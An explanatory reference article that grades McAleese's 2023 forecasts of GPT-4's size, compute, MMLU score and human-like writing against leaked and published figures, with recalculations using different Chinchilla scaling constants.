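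The scaling laws couldn't have predicted the other 1.5 trillion parameters because they cover only training, not the cost of running the model afterwards. Patel and Wong argued that this cost was the main reason for OpenAI's design. A dense model has to load all its parameters from memory to produce each token. They calculated that even eight H100s, Nvidia's newer chips, couldn't run a trillion-parameter dense model fast enough to serve a user well, and they put the practical limit at about 300 billion parameters. A mixture of experts lets a developer build a much larger model while staying under such a limit.

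McAleese could have found a hint of this before February. According to Patel and Wong, SemiAnalysis had outlined GPT-4's architecture on 24 January 2023, 24 days before McAleese posted, in an article whose title said that GPT-4 would break past the practical limit for dense models. In the March post, McAleese listed a dense model among the predictions but named only the text-only claim as clearly incorrect. Nobody outside OpenAI could have graded the dense-model prediction with confidence at that point.

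The 13 trillion training tokens are also closer to McAleese's 4 trillion than they look, because the total reportedly includes text that OpenAI trained on more than once. The entry in *Compute-intensive models* assumes two passes over the text, which would mean about 6.5 trillion different tokens, or 1.6 times McAleese's figure (calculated for this reference). If the leak is right, OpenAI partly avoided the possible shortage of good text by reusing text.

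### Release date, images and context length

The February prediction that GPT-4 would be released in 2023 was correct but easy, since Metaculus forecasters already thought it very likely. McAleese graded a more specific expectation, that the release would come around the middle of the year, and found it too late. That expectation was based on a Metaculus forecast that gave a 50% chance of release by May, so a March release was only mildly surprising.

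McAleese fairly called the text-only prediction the most obviously incorrect one. Users would have taken a while to notice the mistake, because OpenAI released only text input on 14 March and was still testing image input with a single partner. The mistake probably had little effect on his other estimates. According to The Decoder, OpenAI added a separate image component to the language model and trained it on about 2 trillion more tokens, which is small compared with the original 13 trillion. GPT-4 didn't take video, so the example Braun gave a few days earlier was also wrong for this release.

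The predicted context length exactly matched the standard version of GPT-4, but OpenAI's limited-access version could handle four times as much text, about 50 pages. McAleese graded the prediction as partly correct and partly an underestimate. The match deserves slightly less credit than usual because one of OpenAI's existing models already accepted about 8,000 tokens. The Twitter rumour of at least 32,000 tokens was correct.

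### The percentages in McAleese's summary table

The "Difference" column of the summary table in the March post gives 390% for compute, 70 to 570% for parameters and 8.1% for the MMLU score. McAleese calculated these percentages in different ways, so they aren't comparable. The compute figure is the ratio of 2.2e25 to 5.63e24, while the MMLU figure is the error as a share of the true value. The parameter range mixes two measures, since 300 billion is about 70% more than 175 billion, but 1,000 billion is about 570% of it.

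Here are the same comparisons with one measure in each column, calculated for this reference from McAleese's own figures.

| Subject | True value divided by prediction | Error as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.9 | 74% |
| Parameters, if 300 billion | 1.7 | 42% |
| Parameters, if 1,000 billion | 5.7 | 83% |
| MMLU score | 1.09 | 8.1% |

The compute estimate is still much worse than the MMLU one, but the gap is about ninefold by the second measure, compared with almost fiftyfold in the original table. The ratio is more useful for compute and parameters because, when a prediction is too low, the error as a share of the true value can never reach 100%. A guess that is ten times too low has an error of 90%, and one that is a hundred times too low has an error of 99%.

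## How close were the predicted score and abilities, and why was the score too low?

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, 7.5 percentage points above the 78.9% McAleese predicted in the February post. It also set a new record, as McAleese had thought it might. McAleese's guesses for model size and training data were too low, which could explain the whole shortfall or less than half of it, depending on the constants used in the Chinchilla formula. The prediction about human-like writing seems right for most readers but probably not for people who often write with language models.

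### Two versions of the prediction

*GPT-4 Predictions* gives the predicted score as 78.9%, but *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* gives it as 79.4%, and McAleese did not explain the difference. The first version of the retrospective evidently used 78.9%, because a commenter quoted an error of 8.7% from it, and 78.9% is 7.5 points, or 8.7%, below the actual score of 86.4%. The current version gives an error of 8.1%, which matches a prediction of 79.4%. Both percentage errors were checked by calculation for this reference.

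### The dispute over the size of the error

McAleese called the prediction "fairly accurate". A commenter disagreed, arguing that when scores are close to 100%, the share of wrong answers is a better measure. McAleese had predicted that GPT-4 would get about 20% of the questions wrong, but it got 13.6% wrong, so the prediction implied about 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 made. The commenter thought McAleese deserved some credit, but not that much.

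McAleese calculated the commenter's figure as 51% but kept the original measure, replying that the prediction had started from GPT-3's 43.9% and that nobody could have been sure in advance that GPT-4 would get near 100%. Another reply gave a more extreme example, in which the predicted score is 91% and the true score is 99%. By McAleese's measure that error is about 8%, though the prediction implies nine times as many wrong answers as the true score. McAleese answered that a student would get an A with either score. The response to that gave air travel as a counterexample, since 99% safety would mean a couple of dozen crashes an hour and 99.99999% would mean about one a year.

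The commenters' measure is better for someone deciding whether to rely on the model's answers. But neither measure shows how much McAleese's forecast added to what people already knew. Measuring that requires a baseline, and GPT-3 is a generous one because three other models in McAleese's own table had scored much higher. The table below shows how much of the improvement over each baseline McAleese predicted, using 78.9%. The last column uses log odds, as one commenter recommended. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and they give more weight to gains near 100%. The shares are this reference's own calculations.

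| Baseline | Baseline score | Share of the gain predicted, in points | Share of the gain predicted, in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 82% | 75% |
| PaLM | 69.3% | 56% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned PaLM, the previous record | 75.2% | 33% | 28% |

The middle row is probably the fairest comparison. PaLM was the best model on McAleese's line, and it was tested the same way as GPT-4, with five example questions in the prompt and no extra training for the test. By that comparison, McAleese predicted about half of the improvement.

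### Were algorithmic advances the cause?

McAleese's method assumed that GPT-4 would contain no significant algorithmic advances. In March, McAleese called this assumption the method's biggest limitation and suggested that it could explain why the predicted MMLU score was too low. They gave image input as an example of an advance, but it is unlikely to explain the error because MMLU questions are text.

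Wrong inputs are a simpler explanation than algorithmic advances. With the leaked figures of 280 billion parameters in use and 13 trillion tokens, the same formula and line give a loss of 1.83 and a score of 87.7%, slightly above the true score (calculated for this reference). On this calculation, the wrong inputs account for the whole shortfall.

However, the published constants in the Chinchilla formula are faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, four researchers at Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit. One of them was Matthew Barnett, whose Twitter thread had partly inspired McAleese's post. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a graph in its paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Their fit to these runs was:

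L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

They found two reasons why their constants differed from DeepMind's. DeepMind had rounded the exponent for training data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best fit, as DeepMind's researchers later confirmed. The old constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts this explanation of the errors and finds that DeepMind's general advice on balancing size and data still holds.

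The next table repeats McAleese's whole calculation with each set of constants, including the losses of the five earlier models and the line through them. All the scores were calculated for this reference.

| Constants in the formula | McAleese's inputs | Leaked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as published | 78.9% | 87.7% |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 77.3% | 85.5% |
| Epoch AI's | 73.0% | 79.1% |
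| GPT-4's actual score | 86.4% | 86.4% |

The leaked inputs raise the prediction by 6 to 9 points in every row. That is more than the shortfall with the published constants, but less than half of the 13-point shortfall with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's constants deserve more weight because they fit DeepMind's own training runs better. They also suggest that McAleese was lucky, since using them would have made the February prediction 73.0%, below the existing record.

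Epoch AI's constants leave about seven points unexplained. Some of this could come from GPT-4's reported design as a mixture of experts, the kind of advance McAleese left out. The calculation counts only the 280 billion parameters used for each token. Treating GPT-4 as a dense model with all 1.8 trillion parameters would raise the score from 79.1% to 84.4%, so the idle parameters might account for up to five points. But the 13 trillion tokens reportedly include repeats. If each piece of text was used twice, counting it only once would lower the score from 79.1% to 76.9% (this figure and the 84.4% were calculated for this reference).

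There is also some evidence against a large algorithmic advance. After GPT-4's release, a LessWrong user compared it with S-shaped curves fitted to the scores of GPT-3 and PaLM on four other benchmarks, using Epoch AI's compute estimate. GPT-4 scored above the curve on grade-school science questions, below it on two of the other tests, and about on trend overall. The user had expected algorithmic improvements and fine-tuning to put it above the trend. But four tests are very few, and GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score on most of them.

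### How reliable is a line from loss to test scores?

The shortfall may have no special cause. McAleese's line misses GPT-3 by almost nine points and Gopher by almost six, even though both were used to draw it (calculated for this reference), so a 7.5-point miss on a new model is unremarkable. McAleese also acknowledged in a footnote to the March post that the relationship isn't linear. MMLU scores for GPT-3's family rise slowly up to about 10 billion parameters and faster after that, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, is in the slower range.

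Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explained why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss. They studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, and followed each step from the model's probabilities to its score:

1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next.
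2. The scorer discards everything except the listed options and works out the correct answer's share of what remains.
3. The model gets the point only if the correct answer has the largest share.

On a set of science questions, the probability in step 1 rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share in step 2 did so for only about 40%, and the figure was lower still in step 3. The score is harder to predict because it also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong options. A larger model may give more probability to both the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and we can't tell from the loss which gains more.

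Later studies have found the same weakness. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found in existing data that scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested S-shaped scaling laws using each model's true future loss, so errors could come only from the step from loss to score. The average error on MMLU was still 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the average score. A neural network that used the loss on individual tokens and each model's earlier scores reduced the error to 2.0 points. Most of the models tested had a billion parameters or fewer, so the sizes of the errors may not apply to GPT-4.

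McAleese's choice of models made the score harder to predict. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), recent work shows that loss corresponds closely to ability when models share the same training data, even if they differ in size or design. McAleese's five models came from four organisations that had collected their training text separately. This may partly explain why Gopher scored so much higher than GPT-3 at almost the same calculated loss.

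### The mistaken loss figure

McAleese also claimed to have predicted GPT-4's loss fairly accurately, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this. OpenAI published a loss of about 1.2 bits per word, which McAleese converted to 1.73 nats and described as much lower than the predicted 1.87. Bits and nats are units of loss that use logarithms to base 2 and base *e*. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so McAleese should have multiplied by 0.69 to get 0.83 nats, but divided instead.

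Even the corrected figure can't be compared with 1.87, because OpenAI measured it per word rather than per token, and on its own internal code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. The Chinchilla formula can't produce a loss below 1.69, and McAleese's line would give an MMLU score of 108% even for the mistaken 1.73 (calculated for this reference).

McAleese set the 1.73 aside and used the loss of 1.85 they had inferred from GPT-4's MMLU score. Its closeness to 1.87 therefore only reflects that the MMLU prediction was fairly close.

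### OpenAI's own forecasts

OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI predicted the model's loss on its internal code shortly after training began. It fitted a power law with a fixed minimum to the losses of smaller models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very close. McAleese extrapolated across a much smaller gap in compute, since PaLM used about an eighth of GPT-4's reported compute (calculated for this reference). But OpenAI had trained its small models in the same way as GPT-4 and could measure their losses directly.

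OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the one group OpenAI plotted and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. GPT-4 solved 67% of the full test, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5. This supports McAleese's remark that GPT-4 could be "highly capable at programming".

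Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found such long-range forecasts difficult. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, they applied a similar formula to school mathematics problems. They could predict their largest model's results reliably from compute only if they had data from models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute.

OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, whatever its outcome. Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well. OpenAI's report contains no MMLU forecast to compare directly with McAleese's prediction.

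### Other forecasts of MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had commissioned forecasts of the best MMLU score that any model would reach by 30 June 2023, which turned out to be GPT-4's 86.4%. Steinhardt's own forecast, from 17 July 2022, gave a result at least that high roughly a one-in-three chance. The Metaculus crowd was slightly more optimistic on the same date, and slightly more accurate. Collet, a LessWrong commenter, put the crowd's median at 83%. Forecasters on another site, Hypermind, had a median of only 72.5% that July, and the true score was far outside the range they thought likely.

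If Collet's figure is right, the Metaculus crowd came closer than McAleese with seven months less information. But the crowd had an easier question in one respect, because it was predicting the best score by any model, which couldn't be lower than GPT-4's. The crowd and Steinhardt gave probabilities for a range of scores, whereas McAleese gave a single number for MMLU, so it's impossible to say how surprised McAleese should have been.

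### Human-like writing

In March McAleese wrote that GPT-4's text seemed indistinguishable from human writing "from my personal experience", and that there didn't seem to be any quantitative evaluation yet. Personal experience is weak evidence here, because people can't test whether they would notice that GPT-4 wrote a text unless the source is hidden from them.

In blind tests of language models, most people do little better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several of these tests. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50 to 52% accuracy. Poetry readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In another study, untrained people couldn't tell GPT-3's writing from human writing, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. GPT-3 could therefore already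 pass some versions of the test, which suggests that McAleese's prediction was easier to fulfil than it looked.

Some people are much better at recognizing AI-generated text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) tested whether readers could tell articles by humans from articles by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or otherwise changed to hide their origin. People who rarely or never used language models did badly but were confident. The majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

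People don't seem to learn to spot AI text merely by seeing a lot of it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Chein and colleagues in which social media use wasn't significantly linked to the ability to spot AI text. Of the traits they examined, only fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was strongly linked to it. Seeing more human and AI writing mixed together online may even make AI text seem more human.

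The 2025 test used newer, more capable models than the original GPT-4, so the original probably wouldn't have fooled the five experts either, although a more capable model could also have a more recognisable style. McAleese had predicted results for ordinary evaluators like those in the GPT-3 paper, for whom 50% accuracy is plausible. In March 2023, few people had used ChatGPT for more than three months, so practised readers of AI text were much rarer than now.
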